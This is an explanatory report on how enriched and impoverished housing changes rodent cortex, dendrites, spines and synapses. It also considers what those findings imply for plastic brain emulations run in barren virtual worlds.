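# Brain changes from enriched and impoverished housing, and what they imply for emulated brains

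## What are enrichment experiments and brain emulations?

Environmental enrichment is housing that gives a captive animal more space, more varied objects, more exercise and usually more company than a standard laboratory cage. Keepers mostly provide it for humane reasons, as the review *Effect of Environmental Enrichment on the Brain and on Learning and Cognition* points out, but researchers have also long used it as an experimental treatment. Neuroscientists divide rats between enriched and bare cages for some weeks, then compare their brains and find differences.

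A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. No one has yet built a faithful one. Enrichment experiments are relevant to emulation because a working emulation would need surroundings of some kind, if only a simulated room, and real brains change with their surroundings. If the emulation copies that capacity for change, an empty simulated room might alter it in the way a bare cage alters a rat's brain.

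### Neurons, cortex and hippocampus

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain. Each one receives signals on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends its own signals along a thin fibre called the axon. The junction where an axon meets the next cell is a synapse. At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The dendrites of many neurons have small outgrowths called spines, which usually carry one synapse each, so counting spines gives a rough count of connections.

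Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, report that one mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. If two animals differ by a few per cent in synapses per neuron, that amounts to a hundred or more connections per cell.

The cortex is the layered outer sheet of the brain, deeply folded in people and nearly smooth in rats. The occipital cortex, at the back, handles vision, while other areas deal with touch, hearing or movement. The hippocampus lies beneath the cortex. Animals need it for memory and for finding their way around, and it is one of the few parts of the brain where many adult mammals still produce new neurons.

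Plasticity is lasting change in a nervous system caused by activity or experience. Sometimes only the strength of an existing synapse changes. Structural plasticity adds or removes connections or branches, which changes the wiring diagram. Both kinds happen in living brains, but a computer model can easily include one and leave out the other.

### Hebb's pet rats

The enrichment experiments began in the 1940s, when the psychologist Donald Hebb, then working at a primate laboratory in Florida, took home two litters of rats and let his children keep them as pets. For some weeks the rats spent much of their time out of their cages, running about the house. Hebb then tested the seven pets and 25 cage-reared rats from the same colony on a long series of small maze problems, scoring each rat by its wrong turns. All seven pets ranked in the top third of the combined group, and their lead grew as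 the testing went on.

Hebb concluded that a richer early life had left the pets permanently better at learning from new experience. If they had done better only because they were tamer and less upset by handling, he argued, the caged rats would have caught up as weeks of handling tamed them too, but they did not.

Hebb's study was limited evidence, given how heavily people relied on it. He had taken whole litters home, so family differences between the rats could explain some of the result. According to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, a history of his 1949 book, the study's only publication outside the book was a conference abstract. But his students at McGill University followed it up with fuller experiments. The book also proposed that use alters the connections between neurons, which gave anatomists a change to look for.

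Rosenzweig and Bennett (1996), in *Psychobiology of plasticity*, describe how the idea reached the University of California, Berkeley. One of them had attended a seminar that Hebb taught at Harvard in the summer of 1947, using a mimeographed draft of his book as the text. The Berkeley group later modeled its cages on those in the McGill experiments. It found that enriched rats usually learned better, most clearly on complex tasks, but it could not replicate their growing lead over other rats. In three different tests, including the kind of maze Hebb had used, rats from bare cages tended to catch up over a series of trials. These results broadly support Hebb's basic observation but cast some doubt on his word "permanently".

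### The three Berkeley cages

Mark Rosenzweig and the psychologist David Krech worked at Berkeley with the chemist Edward Bennett and the anatomist Marian Diamond. They first trained rats on formal problems, which took a lot of time and money, then switched to varying the housing so that the animals could learn informally. Most later work used their three housing conditions as reference points. *Effects of Environmental Enrichment and Impoverishment on Rat Cerebral Cortex* (Diamond, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 1972) gives the dimensions of the group and solitary cages, and *Response of the Brain to Enrichment* (Diamond, 2001) gives those of the standard cage.

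| Condition | Rats per cage | Cage | Contents and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched (EC) | 10 to 12 | 70 × 70 × 46 cm | Ladders, tunnels, swings and similar objects, changed daily; 30 minutes a day exploring a maze |
| Standard (SC) | 3 | 20 × 20 × 32 cm | Food and water, no objects; the ordinary colony room |
| Impoverished (IC) | 1 | 34 × 20 × 20 cm, solid side walls | Food and water, no objects; a separate, quiet room |

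The experimenters randomly assigned same-sex littermates to different conditions, which removed the family differences that make Hebb's result hard to interpret. Every rat could eat and drink as much as it liked. The brains were labelled with code numbers, so the anatomists did not know which cage each had come from. With these precautions, Bennett, Diamond and Krech (1964) reported in *Chemical and anatomical plasticity of brain* that enriched rats had a heavier and thicker cortex than their restricted littermates.

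If an EC rat has a thicker cortex than its IC brother, company and toys may have thickened the EC rat's cortex, or solitude may have thinned the IC rat's. Researchers cannot tell which happened by comparing only these two groups, so Diamond and colleagues added the standard colony cage to their anatomical work as an intermediate condition.

SC is an odd midpoint, though, because it reflects laboratory habit rather than how a rat would live if left to itself. Diamond later admitted that three rats to a cage was just how the colony had always kept its animals, and that the group had chosen its versions of "enriched" and "impoverished" rather arbitrarily, since no one had designed such a study before. "Enriched" means richer than a standard laboratory cage, and the EC rats still lived in a box with less than half a square metre of floor.

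If the long side of the cage ran along the floor, an IC rat had about 680 square centimetres to itself, compared with 410 to 490 per rat in the group cage. But it had a smaller total area to roam and no objects, and it could not see or touch other rats. In the 1964 experiments, its room was dimly lit as well as quiet. EC and IC therefore differed in many ways, and a difference between the two groups of rats does not by itself show which of these mattered.

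Later laboratories kept the idea but changed the details. Rosenzweig defined enrichment as "a combination of complex inanimate and social stimulation", which reviews such as *Enriched Environments as a Potential Treatment for Developmental Disorders* still quote, and many different cages fit this definition. Diamond's own 2001 account describes five or six objects, changed two or three times a week instead of daily. In the mouse experiments of *Enhancing Effects of Environmental Enrichment on the Functions of Natural Killer Cells*, 10 to 20 animals share an enclosure 1.5 metres square with running wheels, huts and a maze, while the control mice live five to a cage measuring 30.5 by 17 cm. The enriched enclosure has more than four times the floor area of the Berkeley group cage, although it houses much smaller animals.

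*Enriched and Deprived Sensory Experience Induces Structural Changes and Rewires Connectivity* (Bengoetxea, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2012) reports that some researchers doubt whether enrichment should include exercise, such as running on a wheel. Most designs include it because exercise changes the brain in its own right, but this also makes it hard to tell which changes came from the toys and companions.

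### Emulation and simulation

This report distinguishes "emulation" from "simulation", though people often use them as synonyms. A simulation of a brain only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent something plausible, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none.

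The distinction comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which also states it in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

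Brains are probably chaotic, and two chaotic systems that start almost alike soon diverge, so an emulation can't be expected to behave exactly as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done, given the brain's ordinary noise.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders of a brain emulation need a very detailed inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they don't need to understand how the brain thinks. Much of the inventory would come from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. How much of the brain a model must include to count as "whole" is partly a matter of convention. Zanichelli and colleagues use the word only for models with at least 90% of the neurons.

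A brain model also needs something to sense and something to act on. In Sandberg and Bostrom's fully virtual design, one program models the surroundings and another models a body. The body program turns simulated light or contact into nerve signals for the brain model, and the brain model's commands into movement. They thought early or short-lived emulations might manage with very little of this, but that a body and communication would be important over longer periods, especially for a human mind. Because the surroundings are a separate program, even an excellent copy of a brain could be running in a very impoverished environment.

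Existing systems are far from this. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the company's model, a simulated fly brain that drives a simulated body, as "very much a work-in-progress".

### Static and plastic emulations

The connections in a static emulation are fixed, while those in a plastic emulation change with activity. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a static emulation's wiring and synaptic strengths are constants inside the rule F. Its activity can vary, but after a simulated year in an empty room every synapse is the same as it was at the start. In a plastic emulation, the connections are part of the state X, so F updates them as the program runs. Because F also takes in the inputs I, these updates depend partly on the surroundings, which is how a virtual world could alter a virtual brain.

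Zanichelli and colleagues describe a scale with several grades between the two. At the bottom, the network and its synaptic strengths are fixed. Next come models with short-term plasticity, in which a synapse briefly weakens or strengthens after heavy use. In more extensive models, synapses change for longer, for instance according to which of two neurons fired first. Full plasticity, at the top, includes the growth and pruning of connections, so a model in the middle of the scale can learn but cannot gain or lose spines.

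A static emulation makes sense for a limited purpose or a short run, even though the brain it copies keeps changing. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation meant to work faithfully for only a few days could probably do without new neurons, which take more than a week to make a difference. They were less willing to leave out the remodelling of dendrites and synapses, which they thought was likely to matter for learning.

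### Change and harm

A barren virtual world is a simulated environment with little variety, little to act on and no company, roughly a software version of the IC cage. Would a plastic emulation running in one change as animals in IC cages do, and would that change be bad for it?

Whether an emulated brain would change in response to its environment is a question about mechanism, and it does not depend on whether the emulation feels anything. The animal experiments are relevant, as are the rules that the builders put into the model. Those rules may or may not resemble a living brain's closely enough for results from rats to be a guide.

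The question about harm also requires assuming that the emulation has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that concern for animal welfare might in time extend to emulated animals. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) after a wave of online stunts with a new fly connectome. In it, he states that no one has uploaded a fly and that current virtual fly brains are not conscious.

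Even if an emulation has interests, it might lose connections it had no use for without being harmed. An emulation whose connections are fixed might still be miserable in an empty room, if it could feel boredom or loneliness. If an emulation has no interests, losing connections doesn't harm it, though the loss may still be a defect in the model and a nuisance to the people who rely on it.

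## What did the first experiments find in the cortex?

The Berkeley group began by looking for a chemical explanation of why some rats solve mazes better than others. It focused on acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine after neurons have released it as a signal. Rosenzweig and Bennett recall in their 1996 review that the level of this enzyme in a rat's cortex did correlate with its ability to solve spatial problems. But when the group checked the result across six different tests, rats that had worked on harder problems had more enzyme activity in the cortex than rats given easier ones, and rats with no training had the least. This suggested that training itself was changing the enzyme activity. The group began using enriched and solitary cages as a cheaper way to investigate that possibility.

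### From an enzyme to a weight

Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett published the first cage experiment in 1960, using 75 pairs of littermates from six strains of rat. They expected the enriched rats to have more enzyme activity per milligram of tissue throughout the brain. The enriched rats did have more below the cortex, but they had less in the cortex, and the experimenters had no good explanation for this.

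Rosenzweig, Krech and colleagues (1961), in *Effects of Environmental Complexity and Training on Brain Chemistry and Anatomy*, repeated the experiment with 42 pairs from four of the strains. At weaning, at about 25 days, they randomly assigned one rat of each pair to the enriched cage and the other to live alone. The enriched treatment in those years also included daily handling and some formal maze training. At about 105 days, the rats went to the chemists under code numbers. The chemists dissected littermates consecutively, in random order, so that drying tissue or changes in technique would affect both alike. They took small samples from the visual area and the somesthetic area, which handles touch and bodily sensation, then removed the rest of the cortex and weighed each piece to a tenth of a milligram.

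In the visual and somesthetic samples, enzyme activity per milligram was again lower in the enriched rats, by about 3%. This time the experimenters also looked at the tissue weights, which they had previously used only to calculate activity per milligram. The enriched rats' cortex was about 4% heavier than their littermates', while the rest of the brain was, if anything, slightly lighter. Total enzyme activity in the samples was about 1% higher, but because the cortex's weight had increased by more, activity per milligram was lower (1.01 / 1.04 ≈ 0.97).

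An unpredicted finding deserves extra suspicion, since anyone who measures enough quantities will find a difference by chance. The group went back to the weights from the 1960 experiment and found that the visual and somesthetic samples had been 5% heavier in the enriched rats there too. The whole upper cortex differed by only 2%, which was small enough to be chance.

Later summaries simplify these findings. Rosenzweig and Bennett write that enriched experience increased enzyme activity in the cortex, which is true of total activity but not of activity per milligram. In the 1961 data, even the rise in the cortical total was too small to be statistically significant. The evidence was stronger for the weight difference, which no one had predicted, than for the expected rise in enzyme activity.

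In the same data, the weight of the total cortex differed about five times as much between strains as between housing conditions. The experimenters therefore needed littermates, because comparing unrelated rats could easily have hidden the effect of housing. Rosenzweig and colleagues also warned against treating a heavier cortex as a sign of intelligence. One of their strains had a lighter brain than another but did better on several tests of learning.

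### Reading the depth of the cortex

Weighing cannot show whether a heavier cortex has more tissue or denser tissue. Diamond, the anatomist in the group, measured thickness instead. She found a thicker cortex in adult as well as young rats, a result that Bennett and colleagues reported in 1964. In the early thickness studies, the visual cortex of enriched rats was 6.2% thicker than that of rats from impoverished cages, according to a recent review by Domínguez-Oliva, Hernández-Avalos and colleagues (2026), *Influence of environmental enrichment on rodents' brains*.

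Diamond and colleagues described their method in a 1972 paper. They fixed each brain in preservative and cut slices 10 or 20 thousandths of a millimetre thick at nine positions from front to back, using structures beneath the cortex as landmarks to take the slices from the same places in every brain. They then stained the slices, projected them at 22.5 times life size, traced the outlines and measured the depth of the cortex on the tracings with a millimetre ruler. They measured from the corpus callosum, the band of fibres under the cortex, to the top of the cortex's second layer, leaving out the outermost layer because it had never differed between the groups.

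A rat's cortex is between one and a half and two millimetres thick, so a 5% difference is less than a tenth of a millimetre in the brain and about two millimetres on the tracing. The code numbers were essential because an anatomist who knew which rat had lived with the toys could have unintentionally shifted a result that small. The group also took many readings across each slice and averaged the left and right hemispheres.

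### How large the differences were

The 1972 paper compares male littermates of one strain from enriched (EC) and impoverished (IC) housing after 30 days in their cages. Each percentage is the EC average minus the IC average, divided by the IC average. The half-pairs are presumably ties.

| Age in the cages | Area of cortex | Depth, EC over IC | Pairs with EC deeper | Weight, EC over IC | Pairs with EC heavier |
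|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 55 days | Occipital | 4.6% | 23 of 30 | 10.4% | 116 of 135 |
| 25 to 55 days | Somesthetic | 2.2% | 20 of 31 | 4.7% | 99.5 of 135 |
| 60 to 90 days | Occipital | 6.2% | 45 of 50 | 7.8% | 64.5 of 87 |
| 60 to 90 days | Somesthetic | 3.6% | 38 of 50 | 4.9% | 66.5 of 87 |

All eight differences between the group averages are statistically significant, but no one could have confidently told from a single brain which cage it came from. The largest difference was in occipital weight among the younger rats, and even there the solitary brother had the heavier tissue in about one pair in seven. Among the older rats, the solitary brother's was heavier in about one pair in four.

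The pair counts also make the evidence look a little stronger than it is. Ten to twelve enriched rats shared each cage, so a fight or an infection could have affected all of them at once, and the 31 pairs in the younger depth group came from only three experiments. The weight data are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from 21 separate experiments between 1966 and 1969, 13 on the younger rats and eight on the older. The enriched rats had the heavier cortex on average in all 21, which would happen by chance about once in two million tries if housing made no difference.

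The depth and weight differences agree reasonably well in the 60-to-90-day rats. In the younger rats, the weight differences are more than twice the depth differences, and Diamond and colleagues did not explain the gap. The two measures came from different animals, since a brain cut up for weighing can't also be sliced for the microscope. Wet weight also includes the water in the tissue and the outermost layer, which the depth readings leave out. Either of these factors might account for part of the gap. The gap is a reason to treat "about 5%" or "about 10%" as the size of an effect on one measure, not the amount the cortex grew.

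Rosenzweig and Bennett (1978), in *How Plastic Is the Nervous System?*, give typical weight differences over the whole programme of 2 to 3% for the entire brain, about 5% for the cortex, and 1 to 2% for the rest of the brain. The occipital difference often reached 8% or more. They preferred to report the ratio of cortical weight to the weight of the rest of the brain, because both weights increase with body size and dividing one by the other removes most of that influence. Body size could not have produced the result anyway, since the enriched rats had heavier brains despite having lighter bodies, as Mohammed, Zhu and colleagues (2002) point out in *Environmental enrichment and the brain*, a review with Diamond among its authors.

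### Why the back of the cortex changed most

The weight difference in the occipital cortex, the visual area, also developed in rats kept in the dark and in blinded rats, so having more to look at in an enriched cage doesn't explain it. Diamond and colleagues noted that the occipital cortex also receives fibres from elsewhere in the brain, including the hippocampus and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, thirst and hormones. Activity could have reached it by those routes, but that doesn't explain why the occipital cortex should respond more than its neighbours, and the early experiments didn't settle the question.

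The regional pattern was stable. In the 60-to-90-day rats, the group compared a slice through the occipital cortex with one through the somesthetic cortex and found a significantly larger effect in every occipital segment. This unevenness suggests that the enriched rats were not simply healthier or faster-growing. In that case we would expect the whole brain to be bigger, but the tissue outside the cortex hardly changed.

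### Thirty days and eighty days

Longer enrichment did not produce a larger difference in cortical depth. After 30 days, the somesthetic cortex of enriched rats was significantly deeper than that of their IC littermates, but in the 80-day experiments it was not. The occipital difference was still present after 80 days but was smaller. Differences in cortical weight had followed the same course, growing over the first 30 days and then shrinking.

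Enrichment for 30 days produced larger differences in cortical depth than enrichment for 80 days, but some of the apparent advantage of the shorter stay may come from starting at 60 days of age. Rats enriched from 60 to 90 days of age showed significantly larger depth differences than the 80-day group, which was enriched from 25 to 105 days, in 23 of 26 segments of cortex. Rats enriched from 25 to 55 days are a fairer comparison because they started at the same age as the 80-day group. They had larger differences in 23 of 24 segments, but only four of those were statistically significant.

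Diamond suggested in her 2001 review that the cortex thickened early and then lost some of the gain because the enriched cage became monotonous. She also described an unpublished experiment in which the experimenters changed the objects every hour for three hours, four nights a week for four weeks. The rats' cortex grew no thicker than that of rats whose objects changed several times a week. This result does not support the monotony explanation, but it may not rule it out either, since Diamond thought the rapid changes might have been stressful. Another possibility is that the IC rats caught up, because the percentages measure only the difference between the two groups. The 80-day depth figures in the 1972 paper had no third group to show whether the EC rats had fallen back or the IC rats had caught up.

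The cortex changed within days. According to Diamond, one day of enrichment made no measurable difference to its thickness, but four days, from 60 to 64 days of age, thickened one area of visual cortex. Bennett and Rosenzweig (1977), in *Behavioral and Biochemical Methods to Study Brain Responses to Environment and Experience*, report that after four days the total cortex was 2.2% heavier in enriched rats than in impoverished rats. Spending two hours a day in the enriched cage, over 30 or 54 days, had much the same effect on the brain as living there full-time.

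### Older rats

The group started with newly weaned rats because it assumed that only a young brain would respond. Soon after its first reports, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described a brain change that did occur only in young animals. Covering one eye of a young animal reduced the number of cortical cells that responded to that eye, but covering it after an early critical period did not.

Enrichment had an effect even when it began in adulthood. Diamond and colleagues kept 18 pairs of rats in ordinary colony cages until they were 105 days old, then gave them 80 days of EC or IC. The occipital cortex of the enriched rats was 4 to 5% deeper in the segments that showed a significant effect. There were fewer such segments than in the 30-day experiments and the statistics were weaker, partly because there were fewer animals. But the results did not differ significantly anywhere from those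 of rats that had started at 25 days and stayed equally long, and the group concluded that age at the start was not critical. With 18 pairs, they could have missed a moderate difference. Rosenzweig and Bennett later concluded more cautiously that the changes can occur at any age, including in rats that entered the cages at 285 days, but develop somewhat faster and are often larger in young animals.

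Diamond also tested much older rats. In her first attempt, rats enriched from 600 to 630 days of age had longer dendrites, but several of the animals died. In the next experiment, the rats lived three to a cage until they were 766 days old. Half of them then lived in enriched cages until they were 904 days old, about two and a half years, which is very old for a laboratory rat. The experimenters held each rat for a few minutes a day, and Diamond wondered whether this had helped them live so long. After 138 days of enrichment, the enriched rats had a significantly thicker cortex than those that had stayed in standard cages. The increase was about what young adults show after 30 days.

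Nearly all these animals were male, because experimenters wanted to avoid the female hormonal cycle. In the few experiments on females that Diamond describes, enrichment thickened the occipital cortex less than it did in males, and the somesthetic cortex more. When the experimenters piled obstacles in front of the females' food, the females' occipital cortex thickened as much as the males' had. Although the regional pattern was stable, it depended partly on the sex of the rats.

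### Disbelief and replication

Rosenzweig and Bennett write that the first reports met with "scepticism and incredulity". Diamond remembered a man standing up after one of her talks and announcing, "Young lady, that brain cannot change!" (Los Angeles Times obituary, 2017). Even Hebb, whose ideas had prompted the work, advised the group to test its claims more carefully the more important they were.

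Sceptics had respectable evidence for doubting that a month with ladders and tunnels could thicken the cortex. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry removed the eyes of amphibians, rotated them 180 degrees and put them back. The nerve fibres grew back to their old targets in the brain, and the animals saw the world upside down permanently, however much they practised. Sperry concluded that chemical affinities fix the brain's connections whether or not those connections are useful.

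The findings gained acceptance because they were replicated. The Berkeley group repeated its own experiments for years, and according to Mohammed and colleagues, several other laboratories found the same differences in brain weight. La Torre (1968), in *Effect of differential environmental enrichment on brain weight*, did the experiment with two inbred strains of mice. As in the rats, mice raised in a complex environment with extensive maze training had heavier brains than mice raised in isolation, with higher total enzyme activity and a higher ratio of cortical to other brain weight. The two strains also differed from each other. Henderson (1970), in *Brain weight increases resulting from environmental enrichment*, raised hybrid mice in small bare cages, large bare cages or large cages full of objects, and only those with the objects developed heavier brains. Other researchers found similar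 brain effects in gerbils, ground squirrels, cats and monkeys.

The effect also persisted when the treatment changed. Bennett and Rosenzweig report that the group dropped the formal training by 1968 and the daily maze sessions from 1970, after finding that neither measurably increased the brain differences. The effect therefore probably didn't depend on a quirk of the original procedure.

Researchers have since used brain scans to check for these changes without slicing or weighing the brain. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues describe a magnetic resonance imaging study of living mice in which three weeks with running wheels and a rearrangeable maze enlarged several regions involved in movement and navigation by about 10%. The visual and somesthetic cortex were also significantly larger. The 10% can't be compared directly with Diamond's depth figures, because it is a change in volume and the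 mice also had running wheels, but both measures increased.

Their review covers 57 studies, most of them on brain chemistry and new neurons, and describes them individually without pooling the results into one estimate of the effect on thickness. The reviewers' main criticism is that the studies are hard to compare, because laboratories differ in cage size, group size, objects and duration, and many papers describe the contents of the cage only as "toys" or "various objects". Many studies also use solitary animals as controls, which the reviewers think may exaggerate the benefit of enrichment. The same objection applies to the Berkeley percentages, since every figure in the table above compares enriched rats with isolated ones. The difference in the gross anatomy of the cortex is about as well established as anything in this field, but its size depends heavily on what the enriched animals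 are compared with.

### What a thicker cortex might contain

Measuring the cortex's depth locates a change more precisely than weighing it, since depth can be measured separately in the inner and outer parts of the occipital cortex, a few millimetres apart. But neither measurement shows what has grown. As soon as Rosenzweig and colleagues found the extra weight, they listed the possible causes: larger cell bodies, more extensive branches, more or larger glial cells (which support the neurons), more of the fatty sheathing around axons, or more blood vessels. Any of these would thicken the cortex, but their effects on how it works would be very different. Extra blood vessels, for example, would leave the wiring diagram unchanged. For anyone building an emulation from a connectome, knowing that the cortex is 6% deeper is almost useless without knowing which components grew.

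In the stained slices, neurons lay farther apart in an enriched cortex than in an impoverished one, so the cortex had not thickened by packing in more neurons. Diamond and her colleagues suspected that dendrites had pushed them apart.

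## What changes in neurons and their connections?

In an ordinary stained slice, the branches of thousands of neurons overlap, so an anatomist cannot tell whether any one cell has grown. The Golgi method, which dates from the 1870s, avoids this problem by depositing dark silver salts in only a few neurons out of every hundred, apparently at random. The salts fill those neurons to the tips of their dendrites, so an observer can trace their branches and count their spines against a pale background. However, the method shows only a small sample of cells at a single moment, after the animal's death.

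### Longer, bushier dendrites

Ralph Holloway compared the dendrites of enriched and isolated rats in 1966, and Fred Volkmar and William Greenough of the University of Illinois made more detailed comparisons from 1972. They numbered the branches outward from the cell body, adding one at each fork. Rats from complex cages had more of the outer, higher-numbered branches.

*Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) reports that neurons in the upper visual cortex had up to 20% more dendrite in rats raised in complex cages than in rats raised alone. Rosenzweig and Bennett give 25% or more in their 1996 review. Greenough's lower figure seems safer, since his group did much of the counting and "up to" implies that some differences were smaller.

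The Illinois group also kept rats in pairs or small groups in standard cages. These rats had dendrites of intermediate length, usually closer to those of the isolated rats than to those of the enriched rats. If we treat the standard cage as neutral, this suggests that the difference between enriched and isolated rats came more from growth in the enriched rats than from shrinkage in the isolated ones.

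Greenough and colleagues list similar differences in the hearing and touch areas of the cortex, in frontal areas, in the hippocampus, and in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Young adult and middle-aged rats grew longer dendrites too. The differences between housing groups were larger in males in the visual cortex and larger in females in parts of the hippocampus. The visual cortex result fits Diamond's finding that enrichment thickened the occipital cortex less in females.

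### More spines, sometimes

A longer dendrite doesn't necessarily have more synapses, since the same number could be spaced farther apart. Albert Globus and the Berkeley group checked this in 1973 by counting spines. Rosenzweig and Bennett report that the spines were instead denser in enriched rats, with about 10% more per unit length on the basal dendrites, which spread out from the base of the cell body. If a neuron had 20% more dendrite and 10% more spines per unit length, it would have about a third more spines in total (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32).

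Later spine counts vary a great deal. *MEF2C and HDAC5 regulate Egr1 and Arc genes* (2020) reports that spine density on one set of dendrites in the mouse visual cortex was 44% higher after enrichment than in standard cages (0.95 versus 0.66), while dendritic length did not change. But these averages come from three neurons per group. *Complex housing causes a robust increase in dendritic complexity and spine density* (2018) reports a more striking difference in the medial prefrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in planning and emotion. In one part of it, the groups' average spine densities on the main dendrites were more than six standard deviations apart. That would mean almost no overlap between the groups, whereas the Berkeley weights and depths overlapped considerably. The comparison included only four enriched animals and eight controls, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

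Enrichment does not always increase the number of dendritic spines. *Short-Term Environmental Enrichment Enhances Adult Neurogenesis, Vascular Network and Dendritic Complexity* reports that diabetic mice had fewer hippocampal spines than healthy mice in standard cages. Enrichment raised spine density in the diabetic mice but did not significantly change it in the healthy ones. *Aging and environmental influences on two types of dendritic spines* describes spine counts on short lengths of basal dendrite in the occipital cortex of rats aged 90 to 630 days. Enrichment had no effect on lollipop-shaped spines, although their number fell and then recovered as the rats aged.

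Spines change shape as they mature. Thin spines are mostly young, while mushroom-shaped ones, with a large head on a narrow neck, are mature and stable. *Tactile modulation of memory and anxiety requires dentate granule cells* found that enrichment through touch alone increased the density of mushroom spines on hippocampal neurons without affecting the production of new neurons. The Berkeley figure of 10% describes one kind of dendrite in one brain area, so there is little reason to expect the same percentage elsewhere.

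### Synapses per neuron

Researchers need an electron microscope to count all the synapses, because some sit directly on the dendrite and spine counts miss them. Synapse density, the number of synapses in a given volume of tissue, is misleading when the tissue has grown. If a piece of cortex expands by 6% and every neuron in it also gains 6% more synapses, the number per cubic millimetre stays the same, so density alone would not reveal the change.

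The solution is to measure the density of neurons as well, and divide:

synapses per neuron = synapses per cubic millimetre ÷ neurons per cubic millimetre

Dividing synapse density by neuron density gives the number of synapses per neuron, which swelling or shrinkage of the tissue doesn't affect because the volume cancels out. In 1985, Anita Turner and Greenough used this method in the upper layers of the visual cortex and found 20 to 25% more synapses per neuron in enriched rats than in solitary ones. The difference was about 2,000 synapses per neuron, so the solitary rats must have had roughly 8,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

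This is the most direct evidence from the early work that housing changes the number of connections, but it is hard to reconcile with the cortex's modest thickening. If the cortex grew 6% thicker without spreading sideways, 20 to 25% more synapses per neuron would have to be packed about 13 to 18% more tightly. That may have happened, or the upper layers may have changed more than the rest. The 20 to 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole cortex, let alone the whole brain.

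A much larger study, *Experience modifies the synaptome architecture in the developing and adult mouse brain* (Woods, Günar and colleagues, 2026), had different results. It used mice with fluorescent tags on PSD-95 and SAP102, two proteins that hold receptors in place at excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire. Twenty-three mice lived in enriched cages from birth to three months, and 29 lived in standard cages. The researchers mapped an average of 23.9 million synapses per mouse across 100 brain regions, whereas earlier studies had typically sampled fewer than 5,000 in a single region.

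Enrichment did not increase the density of excitatory synapses in any region. If anything, density fell slightly, by a median of 3% across regions. After 20 adult females spent a month in enriched cages, their synapse density was also slightly lower than that of 20 females who had not moved.

This does not directly contradict Turner and Greenough, because Woods and colleagues measured synapse density rather than synapses per neuron. An enriched brain could have a slightly lower density and still have more synapses in total, but the correction is small. If the enriched cortex were 5% larger and 3% less dense, it would contain only about 2% more synapses (1.05 × 0.97 ≈ 1.02). The comparisons also differ, since the early figure comes from comparing enriched rats with isolated ones in a region that responds strongly to housing. The 20 to 25% figure looks like the top of the range.

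The mixture of synapses did change in the mice. Woods and colleagues sorted the synapses into 37 subtypes by size, shape and protein content. Some subtypes became scarcer in the deep layers of the cortex and in many regions below it, while others became more common, especially in the cortex. Enrichment in adulthood affected broadly the same subtypes, although within the cortex it acted more on the upper layers. Deprivation could also change the mixture without changing the total. When the researchers sewed one eyelid shut for less than a week in young mice, particular subtypes became more common in both hemispheres, even in areas for hearing and touch. A map that recorded only the number of synapses would show almost none of these changes.

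### From activity to structure

Researchers have combined evidence from cultured neurons, brain slices, chicks and genetically altered mice to explain how a ladder or a companion could alter a synapse. They have not followed the whole sequence of events in a single enriched rat, so their explanation is best treated as a well-supported outline.

1. **Calcium enters.** Exploring a cage makes neurons fire. At excitatory synapses the sending neuron releases glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving spine. One kind, the NMDA receptor, lets in calcium when the receiving neuron is already active. Because the spine is a small, partly closed compartment, the calcium concentration inside it rises quickly.

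2. **The existing spine changes.** Calcium switches on enzymes, notably one called CaMKII, that help to rebuild the spine's internal skeleton of actin filaments. The head of the spine can then enlarge and take in more AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast signal. This makes the existing synapse stronger without adding a new one.

3. **Genes switch on.** Signals from the synapse also reach the cell nucleus and activate "immediate early genes" such as *Fos*, *Egr1* and *Arc*. Several of these genes make proteins that control other genes, including ones for the parts of a synapse.

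4. **Growth factors act.** Active neurons make more brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), a protein that promotes the growth of dendrites and the maturing of synapses.

5. **A new spine forms.** A dendrite puts out thin, mobile protrusions called filopodia. Mahalakshmi, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Modulators on Dendritic Spines Structure and Functions*, report that only 10 to 20% of them turn into spines.

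6. **The spine stabilises or disappears.** If it acquires the dense patch of receptors and scaffold proteins that a working synapse needs, it may mature into a mushroom shape. Many spines don't last. Between adolescence and adulthood, spines disappear about twice as fast as they form.

More activity does not always produce more spines. Mahalakshmi and colleagues describe an experiment in which short pulses of glutamate lengthened spines but long pulses shrank the same ones. Overactive NMDA receptors can also make spines retract.

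BDNF is not essential to every part of the effect either. Llorens-Martín, Rábano and Ávila (2016), in *The Ever-Changing Morphology of Hippocampal Granule Neurons in Physiology and Pathology*, explain that young hippocampal neurons with little BDNF grow short dendrites with few branches, and that running no longer lengthens them. Yet enrichment still stimulated dendrite growth in mice that lacked the BDNF gene. Enrichment must therefore have another way to stimulate this growth, even if BDNF normally contributes.

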